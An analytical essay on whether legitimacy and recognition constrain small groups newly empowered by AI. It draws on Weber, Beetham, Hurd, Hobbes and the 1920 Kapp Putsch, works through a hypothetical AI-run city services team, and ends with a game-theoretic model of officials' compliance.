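# Legitimacy and Recognition as Limits on Groups Newly Empowered by AI

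## What legitimacy and recognition mean, and who grants them

Legitimacy, in the social sciences, is an audience's belief that an actor is entitled to the role it holds or claims. Recognition is an act by which others treat the actor as holding that role, such as accepting its ambassador, carrying out its orders or signing its contracts. Most writing on these subjects concerns kings, states and courts. They bear on artificial intelligence because AI now lets small groups do analysis, software development, persuasion and organizing that once took a large staff, and a group can acquire those abilities much faster than it can gain legitimacy or recognition.

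At Mingri Xincheng, a Chinese company, fewer than 20 people work with 76 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. *明日新程创始人李笛：不到20人的团队配了76个AI 员工* (佟, 张 and colleagues, 2026) reports founder Li Di's view that a unit this small can adapt quickly when conditions change. If a team like this took up public affairs, it could draft a building code for a city, with the engineering calculations and a reply to every objection, but no builder would have to follow the code until the city council adopted it. The team could also answer letters from a million people, but that would not make it their representative. Something similar may hold in ordinary business. The columnist 龚 (2026), in *一人公司爆火！AI智能体当员工，个体创业时代真的到来？*, argues that clients hesitate to give large or long contracts to a one-person firm because the work could stop if the founder fell ill. AI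 agents do little to ease that worry, because they cannot bear legal responsibility for a mistake.

In late 2026, AI mostly helps small groups with work whose results somebody can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), of the AI evaluator METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are making rapid gains in abilities relevant to AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and scores each task by how long the people took. In its original tests, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. The new tests, which add far longer tasks, show some abilities still growing exponentially. Models are weaker at judgment. METR staff asked them to design new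 evaluations and found none of the results useful. In theory, small teams gain a great deal from AI. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a model in which five engineers with agents match fifty without, partly because five people spend less effort coordinating. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), agents need not share the frictions that limit the size of a human firm. Data from real companies are more mixed. Teo (2026), in *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale*, cites research on more than 2,900 startups in which firms built around AI had fewer staff and fewer layers of management, but considers their durability unproven. Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, finds that solo founders account for 63% of the corporations formed through Stripe's incorporation service so far in the second quarter of 2026. Yet the median solo startup's revenue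 over its first six months fell 23% in 2025, while revenue at the top decile rose 19%, though some of the fall may only reflect more people trying.

### Power and authority

Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever the source of that ability. The source could be money, weapons, skill or good information. Authority is a narrower kind of power, in which people obey because they accept the holder's right to give commands.

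Weber uses a big bank to illustrate the difference between power that comes from a monopoly position and authority. The bank may be able to force other banks into a cartel because refusing would harm their business too much. It would have authority over them only if its managers could give them orders, expect them to obey whatever the orders contained, and supervise their compliance. He concedes that the transition is gradual, with many steps between simple indebtedness and debt slavery.

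A newly empowered group is a small or recent group whose capabilities have outgrown its accepted standing. Most of what AI gives such a group resembles the bank's position in the first case. The group can outbid, outwrite or outcode others, and they may have to adjust to it, but adjusting does not mean they have agreed to take its orders.

People also call experts authorities, which complicates this a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of political authority separates theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to act. A doctor's diagnosis has theoretical authority. A group with the best epidemic forecasts in the country might gain that kind of authority too, but closing schools would still take a decision by someone with the power to close them.

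### Believed entitlement and actual entitlement

In its descriptive sense, legitimacy depends on what an audience believes. Weber used the term this way and traced the belief to long custom, a leader's apparent gifts, or the rules for filling an office. *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (Ian Hurd, 1999) treats legitimacy as a relation between an actor and an institution that depends on how the actor perceives the institution, whether or not an outsider would find it just. A group can therefore be fully legitimate to its own followers even if the tax office grants it no legitimacy.

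Normative legitimacy is the moral question of whether a group is entitled to its role. Philosophers disagree about the test, and the disagreement matters a lot for a group whose main asset is competence. An AI-equipped team might, for example, work out better rules for sharing a river than the farmers along it have managed themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes Joseph Raz's view that authority is normally justified when people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by using their own judgment. If the farmers would do better in this way by following the team's rules, the team has at least the beginnings of a claim. John Locke, on the usual reading, required consent, so a team that nobody has agreed to has no claim, however good its rules are. Thomas Hobbes thought a sovereign was legitimate for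 as long as it protected its subjects, which makes ruling legitimately hardly different from ruling effectively.

On Raz's view, then, the team might be entitled to direct the farmers even if none of them believed it was. The opposite error, belief without entitlement, is more worrying where AI can easily produce persuasive text and invented supporters. David Beetham, in an objection to Weber quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that people's belief in the legitimacy of a power relationship is not enough to make it legitimate. It is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs". Suppose the farmers think that a group may speak for them only if most of them support it, and the team shows them a list of supporters who do not exist. The team would have legitimacy by Weber's test for as long as the farmers were deceived, but it would never have had any by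 Beetham's, because it fails the farmers' own standard. Their belief would probably also be fragile, since a single audit of the list could end it.

### Publics, officials, markets and foreign states

When a group wants to govern, regulate, trade or represent people, acceptance by the public, officials, markets and foreign states matters most. The Kapp Putsch, a failed coup in Germany in March 1920, shows what the public and officials can do by withholding recognition, and partly shows what markets can do.

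On the morning of March 13, 1920, a rebel brigade marched into Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, who directed agricultural credit banks in East Prussia, proclaimed himself Chancellor. The army would not fight the rebels, and the cabinet had left for Dresden. *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (Brecht, 1966) is an account by a civil servant who was in the Chancellery that morning. Brecht remembered that the first decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked bare without an official stamp, so he put the building's metal stamps in his overcoat and later left with them. One of Kapp's men arrived with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked if Brecht would work for the Chancellor. Brecht replied that he already did, and that the Chancellor was Gustav Bauer. The man pointed out that Brecht had sworn an oath to the Kaiser and had then worked for the republican leader, Friedrich Ebert. Brecht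 answered that the Kaiser's last constitutional Chancellor had told officials to work for Ebert, but nobody with the right to do so had told them to work for Kapp.

Officials recognize a ruler by carrying out his orders in the name of their office. If they refuse, he controls only the building he occupies. The public's recognition is easier to overlook because it mostly consists of going to work as usual. During the Kapp Putsch of 1920, the government's Social Democrats called a general strike. By March 15, according to the online archive German History in Documents and Images, traffic had stopped and the electricity, gas and water lines in Berlin were not working. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to pay the putschists. A central bank is only a partial stand-in for markets, but private lenders and suppliers make the same decision when someone asks for money or goods on the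 authority of an office. Kapp, who led the putsch, gave up on March 17.

Foreign governments, which play no part in Brecht's story, recognize a government most plainly by receiving its ambassador. A government whose ambassador they will not receive may run its country well and still have nobody abroad who can speak or sign for it through the ordinary channels.

An audience may neither fully accept nor fully refuse a claim to power. General Märcker, who commanded the region around Dresden, would not work with Kapp but would not back Ebert unconditionally either. Loyalty to procedure can also serve a bad cause. In 1932 and 1933, Brecht notes, the constitutional President appointed the new Chancellors, Papen and then Hitler, and most ministerial officials again sided with the President. The belief in lawful appointment that had hindered Kapp now helped Hitler, a clear case of descriptive legitimacy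 without normative legitimacy.

The officials' refusal mattered because Kapp needed officials to govern. Weber thought nearly every ruler has this need, because ruling a large number of people normally takes a staff, and a staff held by pay alone is unstable. He allowed that a ruler with a loyal guard and helpless subjects could stop even pretending to be legitimate to them, but the ruler's relation to the guard would still have its own basis of legitimacy. AI agents able to do the staff's work would weaken Weber's argument. That possibility is central to a report on AI-enabled coups by the research group Forethought.

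### Fear, advantage and belief

Hurd distinguishes three reasons why people obey a rule or a ruler. They may fear punishment (coercion), think obedience benefits them (self-interest), or believe that the rule or ruler ought to be obeyed (legitimacy). He expects to find these reasons mixed in practice.

It is hard to tell from outside whether people comply with a government out of fear, for convenience or because they believe it is legitimate. During the Kapp Putsch, Otto Meissner, who worked in President Ebert's office, drove from Berlin to join the government in Stuttgart. He carried letters of recommendation from both sides and showed whichever suited the people who had stopped his car. He once showed his Kapp papers to a group of Communists, who let him go on only after long discussions. One of Kapp's sentries would have seen a driver who stopped when told to and handed over the right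 letter. A driver who was afraid of the rifles, one who only wanted to get to Stuttgart and one who sincerely took Kapp for the Chancellor would all have done the same. Measuring acceptance of the new government by the share of cars that stopped would have given a figure close to 100 percent, whatever the drivers believed.

These reasons for obeying lead to different behavior when circumstances change. Where people obey from fear, Hurd expects heavy spending on surveillance and little compliance when no one is watching. People who obey for advantage keep reassessing, and leave when they find a better option. Those who believe in the rule need less watching, so legitimacy reduces enforcement in the long run, although it takes more resources to establish at first. Hurd also thinks that most social structures begin in coercion or self-interest and may acquire legitimacy later, so a group's origins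 do not determine why people obey it now.

Weber knew that people often feign loyalty out of opportunism, or submit because they see no alternative. He cared about whether people treat a claim to authority as valid to a significant degree. A ruler can therefore be secure even if many of his subjects privately have no respect for him, and a newly empowered group would not have to convince everybody that its authority is legitimate.

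### What each kind of evidence can show

Hurd considered five ways of detecting legitimacy and thought none conclusive. The most obvious is to count how often people comply, but he asks what anyone would learn from finding that states follow a rule 70 percent of the time, or 20, or 98. The same doubt applies to statistical records of new organizations or coups. These records cover many cases over long periods and can show, for example, that recognized groups last longer than unrecognized ones. But it is hard to tell from them whether recognition is the reason, because the strength that helps a group survive also makes others willing to deal with it.

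Surveys get closer to motives because researchers can ask people about them. But people do not always know why they act, and leaders in particular have reason to present themselves as either good citizens or hard-headed operators. Answering a questionnaire also requires no sacrifice, whereas the Berlin strikers went without water. Experiments are better than the other methods here at identifying causes, because a researcher can change how a decision was made, keep its content fixed, and see whether people accept it more readily. But they usually involve low stakes, a short time span and an authority that exists only for the study.

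Legal documents record the tests that courts and governments say they apply when they recognize someone. These documents are most informative when a government breaks its own rule and feels obliged to explain why, though the explanation may be insincere. We can use theory to work out what each motive would lead people to do, and so what to look for, but not how common the motive is.

Case histories show the order of events and how a refusal took effect. They can also show whether other centers of power came to the aid of a threatened institution, which Hurd, following the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, counts as a possible sign of legitimacy. They rarely show how much each cause contributed to the outcome. Brecht attributed Kapp's collapse equally to the shallowness of the venture, the resistance of the working classes and the loyalty of most of the senior officials, but he was himself an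 official and was writing more than forty years later.

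## Weber's three grounds of authority and a newcomer's claim to each

Weber classified systems of authority by whether rulers base their claim to obedience on law, long custom or extraordinary personal gifts. He thought the kind of claim shaped most other features of a system, including who works for the ruler and how the ruler gives orders.

An invented case helps to show what a newcomer would need to make each claim. Twelve people in a city of 300,000, where services have been getting worse for years, build a system of AI agents that plans bus routes, schedules refuse collection, finds leaks in the water mains and checks building plans. Drivers and refuse crews start to follow its schedules because the schedules work. Within a year the buses are punctual, and the planning office, which relies on the system's checks, issues permits in three days instead of four months. Nobody elected the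 twelve and no law mentions them, but this hardly matters while they only give advice. If they wanted to ban garden watering in a dry summer and fine anyone who ignored the ban, they would need residents, and the people who would collect the fines, to accept that they may decide such things.

### Offices under rules

Legal-rational authority rests on the belief that properly made rules are binding and that officeholders may give the orders those rules allow. People obey the rules rather than the person giving the order. A building inspector can order a man to take down an unsafe wall but not to wash his car.

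Weber describes the staff as full-time officials whom a superior appoints for their technical training. They draw fixed salaries, keep written records and answer to the office above, to which citizens can also appeal. Succession is easy because the office remains when an official leaves, and someone else fills it under the same rules. Only the person at the top is chosen another way, such as by election.

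This kind of authority can break down when a government fails badly or when people get used to ignoring the law. Weber saw both in Germany at the end of the First World War. Defeat had cost the government its prestige, and habitual illegality had weakened discipline in the army and in industry. Yet officials kept working under the new rulers. Weber thought this was only partly out of concern for their jobs and pensions. The officials also knew that the whole population would go without basic necessities if they stopped work, and the new rulers appealed successfully to their sense of duty.

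The twelve could also appeal to the city officials' sense of duty to the public, but that might not be enough. Sixteen months after the revolution, Kapp, whom nobody had lawfully appointed, could not get senior officials to work for him. A sense of public duty seems to have helped a newcomer mainly when officials could also see some kind of lawful handover.

The obvious course for the twelve is therefore to obtain an office under the existing rules. One of them could run for mayor. Others could apply for posts in the water department, where the rules require the competence they have. Such posts carry authority only within a limited area, so a head of water might be able to ban garden watering but would have no say over buses. The council could also hire the group and adopt a bylaw that makes the system's permit decisions final. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes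 the general case, in which a machine's outputs gain authority from an organization's rules although the machine does not hold authority as a person in a role does. Builders would be obeying the bylaw, which the council could repeal.

If the council could not run its buses without the group's software, a contract would leave it in the position of a feudal lord. Unlike Weber's officials, the twelve own the equipment they work with, as did feudal knights, who brought their own arms. A lord had to rely on such knights to keep their oaths, and Western princes escaped this dependence only by building up paid armies and trained officials under their own control. Weber also observed that a trained permanent official usually gets his way in the long run against a minister who is not a specialist. So the twelve might get most of what they wanted without any authority of their own, as long as the council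 kept signing.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that people who use AI for credit scoring, hiring or diagnosis implicitly transfer legitimacy to it, because they take its outputs to be objective. In the paper's view, this extends legal-rational authority without the accountability that Weber took for granted. Its example is a fraud-detection system at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims. The paper concludes that ordinary legal and bureaucratic mechanisms cannot repair such harm, but that seems too strong as a general rule. A council using such a system could give residents a right of appeal to a human official, and would need to if it wanted the system's decisions to have the same standing as an official's.

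### Long custom

Traditional authority rests on the belief that an order is sacred because it has always existed. People obey a particular person, chosen by inherited rules, who may do as he likes where custom sets no rule. His staff are kinsmen, slaves, household servants, favorites or vassals, tied to him by personal loyalty. Succession often follows a customary rule of inheritance. If he breaks with custom, people turn against him but don't challenge the system itself.

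The twelve have no history, so they would have to acquire the backing of custom quickly. Weber writes that in a purely traditional system nobody can openly make new law, so rulers present an innovation as an ancient rule that some wise person has just rediscovered. The twelve could likewise call themselves the revived Water Board of 1890. Weber noticed something similar in the genealogists who worked for America's newly rich families. But such a claim relies only on someone else's tradition, and anybody with access to the city archives could check it.

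Habit forms much faster. After a few months, residents might put out their bins on whatever day the app gave them without thinking about it. Weber called this prompt, automatic obedience discipline. He did not think habit could sustain a system of authority, even together with affection and personal advantage, unless people also believed in its legitimacy. A resident who puts out the bins on Tuesdays may still refuse to pay a fine. Weber did not say how many years it takes for habit to turn into belief. He did think that people's belief in legality becomes partly traditional as they get used to it, so the surest way for the twelve to gain the support of custom may be to hold an office for a long time.

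### Extraordinary gifts and the need for proof

Charismatic authority rests on the belief that a person has exceptional, perhaps superhuman, powers, whether or not the person really has them. Weber's examples include Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a very sophisticated swindler. The staff are disciples whom the leader calls because they seem to have gifts of their own. They have no rank, salary or career, and live on donations or plunder. There is no rule for choosing a successor. The authority fades when the leader goes too long without success, above all when followers stop benefiting. In China, the emperor could be forced to do public penance after a drought or a flood, and might even lose the throne, because the disaster showed that he lacked the virtue his position required.

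Newcomers usually claim charismatic authority because the other two grounds are unavailable to them. They have no long past to point to, and the existing rules have normally given the offices to someone else. In his introduction to Weber, the sociologist Talcott Parsons calls the charismatic leader "always in some sense a revolutionary", since the leader's claim conflicts with whatever makes the established order legitimate. Weber thought the German revolutionaries of 1918 could take power only because charismatic leaders arose and gathered followers, and could keep it only because the old bureaucracy went on working.

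By Weber's account, people might take even punctual buses as proof of charisma. He wrote that a ruler who depends on popular votes will try to win glory in war or improve people's material welfare, and that people will take success in either as proof of charisma. If the water mains burst one winter and the twelve had the water back on within a day, while city hall was still holding meetings, many residents might conclude that these were remarkable people who ought to be in charge.

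There are also good reasons for doubt. Followers of a charismatic leader feel a duty to recognize him, and proof of his gift confirms a duty they already had. A resident who likes the buses feels no such duty and is more like a satisfied customer. Charisma also belongs outside everyday life, and refuse collection is routine. Residents would soon stop being impressed by punctual collections, but they would notice a missed week. They might also credit the software instead of the twelve. If a rival could rent the same AI models and run the buses equally well, the gift would no longer set the twelve apart.

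AI companies may have found a way to postpone proving that they can deliver what they promise. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic build authority by describing a future that nobody can reach without them, which makes their role look necessary and not merely commercial. A state, by contrast, has to claim public authority openly and let people contest the claim. The companies' position somewhat resembles a prophet's, because disappointing results today matter less when the promised benefits are years away. The likeness is limited because a prophet's followers obey him, and most people who believe a company's forecast don't take orders from the company.

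### From gift to office

Pure charisma does not last. Weber used the term "routinization" for its conversion into custom or office. He argued that this happens because disciples want families and a secure income, gifts and plunder cannot pay for a permanent administration, and the leader eventually dies.

The followers then need a successor. They may search for someone with the right signs, as in the choice of a new Dalai Lama, or consult an oracle or draw lots. The leader may have named an heir, or the disciples may choose one whom the community then recognizes. People may also come to believe that the gift runs in a family or that a ritual such as consecration can pass it on. In each case, people's belief shifts from the person to the way of choosing. In the Christian church, for example, the power to absolve mortal sins first belonged to martyrs and ascetics with personal charisma, and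 later to the office of bishop or priest, whatever the man was like.

The twelve would feel the same pressures early on. Suppose residents trust one member most, an engineer who explained the water crisis on local radio every night, and she takes a job elsewhere. The other eleven can name a successor, but the residents' trust was in her personally. The group has to pay for computing every month, while donations dwindle once a crisis is over, so it will want a regular charge, which it can enforce only with some legal power. Members who worked unpaid in the first winter will want salaries by the third.

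Their best move may be to ask for a vote while residents are still grateful. Weber describes how charisma can turn democratic. At first people think they must recognize the leader because he is legitimate, and later they think he is legitimate because they recognize him. Both Napoleons held plebiscites after seizing power by force, and Weber noted that a plebiscite could legitimize a ruler even when the people's free confidence in him was a fiction. If the city's rules allowed a referendum on making the twelve its service board, a win would give them something close to an office, though voters who can appoint a board will also expect to be able to dismiss it.

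### Software in place of a staff

A ruler's staff must believe in the ruler too, because pay alone makes for an unstable bond. Weber adds that a ruler is stronger than any one member of the staff but weaker than all of them together. If enough of them are slow to carry out his orders, they can make him powerless without having agreed to do so. They also have a self-interested stake in his legitimacy, because their posts and incomes come from him and any doubt about his right to rule extends to their right to their positions.

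*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) starts from Weber's distinction between the right to give a command and the probability that people will obey it. It argues that human staff persistently organize themselves in ways that open a gap between the two. AI agents have no posts or pensions to protect, and the paper argues that they have no such tendency. It concludes that the gap moves rather than closes, and now lies with the people who design and configure the agents, who often escape scrutiny. This assumes that the agents reliably follow their configuration.

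If that assumption holds, a leader of the twelve would need the loyalty of eleven people, while a mayor needs the loyalty of thousands. Each of the eleven would matter far more than a clerk does, especially anyone who could change the agents' instructions. A clerk who disliked the watering ban could delay a few letters, but an engineer with the right password could stop enforcement across the city. The company that supplies the AI model would also matter. If the twelve rent the model, the company owns part of their means of administration, and Weber thought a staff could break with its chief most easily when its members controlled such means themselves.

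The twelve would still depend on people outside the group. Someone has to mend the water main, and someone has to collect the fine from a resident who refuses to pay. The police officer and the judge who would enforce that fine work for other institutions, so the twelve would have to persuade them to cooperate, which Kapp failed to do with the officials in Berlin. Automating the judge would not help, because a ruling is binding only if the law recognizes whoever issued it.

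Officials also take the blame for bad decisions. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) treats Weber's bureaucracy as a system for assigning responsibility among people, and in a democracy that responsibility leads back to elected representatives. The paper holds that AI can have the same place in that system as its structures and procedures, which have no moral status, while humans remain responsible. If AI agents did the work of 3,000 officials, a resident whose cellar had flooded because of a bad decision would want a person to hold responsible, but she would find only the twelve, who answer to no elected representative.

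### Rules, shared beliefs and consent

In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) called Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster". He argued that if legitimacy were only belief, rulers could get it through good public relations, and we would have to conclude that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor.

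He proposed that power is legitimate to the extent that it meets three conditions. The holders must acquire and use it according to established rules. Beliefs shared by rulers and ruled must justify those rules. And the ruled, or at least the most significant among them, must express consent through actions such as voting or swearing an oath. A coup fails the first condition because it breaks the rules. Hereditary rule fails the second when people stop believing that birth makes anyone superior. Mass disobedience withdraws the consent that the third requires.

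Beetham looked for evidence of legitimacy in public facts rather than private opinions. In Britain, where people believed in representation, election results had drifted away from the share of votes cast. He thought the system was losing legitimacy before people publicly acknowledged it. He also thought consent counted whatever the motive. Someone who swears an oath for selfish reasons has still made a public commitment, and the ruler can point to it when dealing with outsiders.

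He also thought that Weber had mistaken three ingredients of legitimacy for three complete types. On this reading, legal authority is rule-following without the beliefs that justify the rules, tradition is one of many such beliefs, and charisma is consent on its own. Ingold and Paul (2014), in *Multiple Legitimitäten*, also call the typology incomplete and incoherent, and they draw on Beetham to propose three dimensions of their own.

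The twelve perform excellently, but that meets only part of one of Beetham's conditions. They hold no office, so their watering ban breaks the rules. Power must also fit shared beliefs about where authority comes from, what qualities its holders need and whether it serves the general interest. The group does well on the last two, but most residents of a democratic city think that the power to fine people comes from voters. Beetham also requires consent, and an action counts only if people in that society understand it as consent to the power in question. 200,000 residents may have installed the group's app, but in doing so they agreed, at most, to use a service.

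Beetham argued that rulers who lack legitimacy because they fail these conditions may be able to keep order, but they struggle to get people to cooperate or make sacrifices. Poland's communist government repeatedly tried economic reform and met public resistance each time. In 1990 President Jaruzelski remarked that a government with public confidence could now demand sacrifices. The watering ban would be the first sacrifice the twelve had asked of anyone.

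Beetham made an exception for slave owners and early factory owners, who could do without legitimacy in their workers' eyes because replacements were plentiful and the quality of the work hardly mattered. AI agents might extend this exception to skilled administration, since they can replace officials without making the work worse. They cannot extend it to the gardeners, because the gardeners have to turn off their own taps.

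Beetham himself sets out one defense of Weber, which is that people have reasons for believing in legitimacy, that Weber studied those reasons, and that later social scientists, not Weber, reduced belief to propaganda. Beetham had some sympathy with this defense but thought that Weber's definition still led researchers to look in the wrong place. Another defense is that Weber did not expect to find his types in pure form. He wrote that legal authority is "never purely legal", since habit and success also support it, and this greatly weakens the charge that he turned ingredients of legitimacy into complete types.

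*Legitimacy without Liberalism* (2017) defends Weber's standard on moral grounds. A state that is stable because its people accept it needs little violence or intimidation, and researchers can measure acceptance without making controversial value judgments. *Critical Responsiveness* proposes to repair the standard by filtering people's support for their rulers according to how they came to believe in the rulers' legitimacy. Residents' support for the twelve would presumably pass this filter if they had compared repair times, but it might not if the group's own chatbots had persuaded them.

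Residents' present beliefs, even mistaken ones, are probably a better guide than Beetham's conditions to whether they will obey the ban next week. The conditions are more useful for finding how an opponent could challenge the ban. Despite the group's popularity, an opponent could still object that the council never voted on it.

### Performance as a ground of its own

Another criticism of Weber is that he left out a ground. Residents might think the twelve should run the city because they run it well, even if no law or custom supports them and nobody finds them extraordinary. *Will Power Return to the Clouds* (2025) adds two types of authority to Weber's three. "Rational-technical" authority draws its legitimacy from statistical optimization and claims of objectivity. "Agentic-technical" authority covers AI agents that plan and act with some independence, so that accountability shifts to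 a combination of people and machines. The first type describes a reason for obeying, but the second mainly describes who does the work, and it is unclear why anyone would obey for that reason.

Raz's view that authority rests on how well it serves the people who obey is the best philosophical support for basing authority on performance. It is also demanding for those people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a legitimate directive replaces some of a person's other reasons rather than being weighed against them. A resident with wilting tomatoes would have to leave the tap off because the twelve had decided the matter, even if she doubted their forecast. Their record might justify such deference, but many people would admire the record without deferring, and would still water their tomatoes.

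Weber thought that persistent failure could ruin any government, however lawful, but he treated success as proof of charisma and not as a separate source of the right to rule. This distinction is worth keeping because people who obey because they benefit from it are acting from what Hurd calls self-interest. Performance would be a ground of legitimacy in its own right only if residents kept obeying through a bad winter because they felt that the twelve had earned the right to decide. Some residents might feel this, while others would just not have found an alternative yet.

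*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that treating an AI system as legitimate because it is well aligned, meaning that it pursues the right objectives and behaves safely, "mistakes performance for authorization". The paper asks by what right such systems govern people, however good their results. This is a strong objection to the view that good results entitle anyone to rule, but it does not settle whether people in fact accept rulers because of their results.

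In the early 1900s Weber put a version of that question to some American workers, asking why they let party politicians govern them when so many could be bought. They answered that in such a big country there was plenty left for everybody even after the stealing, and that they could treat these politicians with contempt, whereas trained officials of the German kind would lord it over them. This is only an anecdote, but the workers seem to have considered more competent rulers and preferred the ones they could look down on. The twelve could lose an election to a politician of that sort even if they ran the buses perfectly.

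## Does legitimacy limit power or follow it? Arguments and models

Weber and Beetham disagreed about what makes a ruler legitimate, but both thought that rulers generally need legitimacy. An older view is that legitimacy follows from control. If so, the twelve should worry less about whether residents think they have the right to ban garden watering than about whether anyone can stop them.

### Protection in return for obedience

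After the army expelled the members of the English Parliament who wanted a settlement with the king, the remaining members had Charles I tried and beheaded in January 1649. They then abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords. Nothing in the old constitution allowed them to do this, but they had an army that had won two civil wars. That autumn they began requiring officeholders to promise to be faithful to the new Commonwealth, "without a King or House of Lords". In January 1650 they extended this promise, known as the Engagement, to all men aged 18 or over. A man who refused could not sue in court.

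Many of these men had already sworn to defend the king, so the government's defenders needed reasons for signing that did not depend on approving of the government. Francis Rous, a member of Parliament, cited St. Paul's instruction to obey the powers that be, and noted that the English had obeyed several kings with doubtful titles. Anthony Ascham argued that ordinary people in a civil war cannot settle which side has the better claim, and may obey whichever side has them in its power. Critics, many of them Presbyterians, answered that possession gives a usurper no more right than it gives a thief.

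In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes tied the duty to obey to protection. He therefore argued that people who live openly under a conqueror's protection have consented to the conqueror's rule, even if they consented out of fear. He added that hardly any state could justify its beginnings in conscience. If a bad beginning cancelled the duty to obey, almost nobody would owe obedience to anyone.

The Engagement is awkward evidence for this view. The new rulers already had control through the army, but they still asked every man in England for a promise, so they seem to have wanted something the army could not give them. Yet they cannot have learned much about what people believed, because Rous and Ascham had explained how to sign without believing that the government was entitled to rule.

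The political scientist Adam Przeworski made a modern version of this argument in a 1986 essay on transitions to democracy. He held that a regime's stability depends on whether people have an alternative they prefer, not on whether they think the regime is legitimate. A citizen who despises the government but sees no organized rival has nothing to join, so she goes to work as usual. A regime can therefore last for decades with few believers. It is in danger once its opponents organize, because isolated citizens then have a real choice.

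If Przeworski is right, AI that makes organizing easier threatens existing rulers more than AI that spreads contempt for them. The twelve would gain nothing from the city council's unpopularity alone, but they might gain a lot from being the only other people who could run the buses. His argument doesn't explain why only some groups manage to organize an alternative. People may be slow to join a group that they think has no right to rule, in which case legitimacy would still matter because it would affect which groups can organize.

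### Rule by opinion

In his 1741 essay "Of the First Principles of Government", David Hume argued that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion, because the governed always outnumber them and so have more force on their side. He thought this was as true of military despots as of free governments. The sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who controlled those subjects for him, by persuading them.

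Hume's "opinion" is broader than legitimacy. It includes opinion of right, the belief that the rulers are entitled to power, and opinion of interest, the belief that government is useful and that the present one is as good as any that could easily replace it. The second part of opinion of interest is very close to Przeworski's point about alternatives. Hume traced even fear of a tyrant to opinion. A tyrant can overpower few people by his own strength, so people fear him because others obey him, or because they suppose that others would.

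Hobbes was closer to this view than *Leviathan* suggests. In *Behemoth*, his later history of the civil war, he wrote that the power of the mighty has no foundation except in what the people believe. Both men therefore thought that rulers depend on other people's beliefs, but it is less clear whether those people have to believe that the ruler is entitled to rule, or only that everyone else will obey him.

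### An official's choice

A coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do, can separate these two beliefs. Suppose the head of the city's water department must decide whether to enforce the twelve's watering ban. If she backs the twelve and they end up in charge, she gains 1, perhaps through a promotion. If she backs them and they fail, she loses 3, because the council will dismiss her. If she refuses, she gets 0 either way. Let *p* be the chance that the twelve end up in charge. Her expected gain from backing them is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, which is positive only if *p* is greater than 0.75.

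That chance depends on her colleagues. Suppose there are 100 officials with the same payoffs, and the chance of success equals the share of them who comply. If each expects the others to comply, success looks almost certain, so they all comply. If each expects the others to refuse, they all refuse. Either expectation comes true, and the officials' opinions of the twelve can be the same in both cases. On these assumptions, a newcomer could win even if no official thought it was entitled to rule.

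Now suppose that the head of the water department also cares about doing what she thinks is right. Let *v* be the value this adds to complying, whoever wins. It is positive if she thinks the twelve are entitled to give the order and negative if she thinks they are not. Complying is now worth 4*p* − 3 + *v*, so she complies only if *p* is greater than (3 − *v*)/4.

| Value of conviction (*v*) | Chance of success above which she complies |
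|---|---|
| −1 | 1 (even certain success only breaks even) |
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 (she complies if there is any chance at all) |

Three hypothetical officials all think the twelve have a 0.8 chance of winning. One believes they are legitimate (*v* = 1), one has no view (*v* = 0) and one thinks they are usurpers (*v* = −1). The believer and the official with no view both comply, so an observer can't tell them apart. Then the council announces that it will fight the ban in court, and everyone's estimate falls to 0.6. The official with no view stops complying while the believer continues, which is why legitimacy is easiest to detect when a ruler seems to be losing.

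Some officials' belief can also change what the rest expect. If 70 of the 100 have a *v* of 1 and comply, the chance of success is 0.7, which is too low for the 30 who have no view. If 80 comply out of conviction, the chance is 0.8 and the other 20 join them, although they still have no view. Yet even 100 believers might all refuse if each expected the others to refuse, because a believer still needs a chance above 0.5. They would have to know that their colleagues believed too. A public vote helps because everyone sees the result and knows that everyone else has seen it.

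The game as it stands does not predict whether everyone will comply or everyone will refuse. Economists often deal with this by assuming that each person has a slightly different private estimate of the existing regime's strength. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) applies this method to coups, measuring a regime's strength by the share of potential participants who would have to join to bring it down. When the private estimates are very accurate, a person who is only just willing to join doesn't know what share of the others are more hopeful than she is, so she treats every level of turnout as equally likely. If a quarter of the potential participants must join, she puts the chance of success at 0.75.

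With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, the newcomer therefore wins only if it needs the support of a quarter of the officials or fewer. Adding a conviction worth 1 to everyone's payoff raises that figure to half, while a conviction worth −1 lowers it to zero, so the newcomer can win only if it needs no officials. On this reasoning, legitimacy limits power by setting how much resistance a newcomer can overcome, though a newcomer facing a weak enough opponent can win without it. Baker and colleagues note that laboratory experiments have given only limited support to this way of selecting an outcome.

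### Several mechanisms under one word

The game can also show why some social scientists distrust the idea of legitimacy. In *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, Marquez (2015) argues that explanations of political order that rely on the word conceal very different, often inconsistent, accounts of what makes people obey. He recommends that researchers drop it and describe the particular mechanisms instead, though he grants that it may be useful in ordinary public debate.

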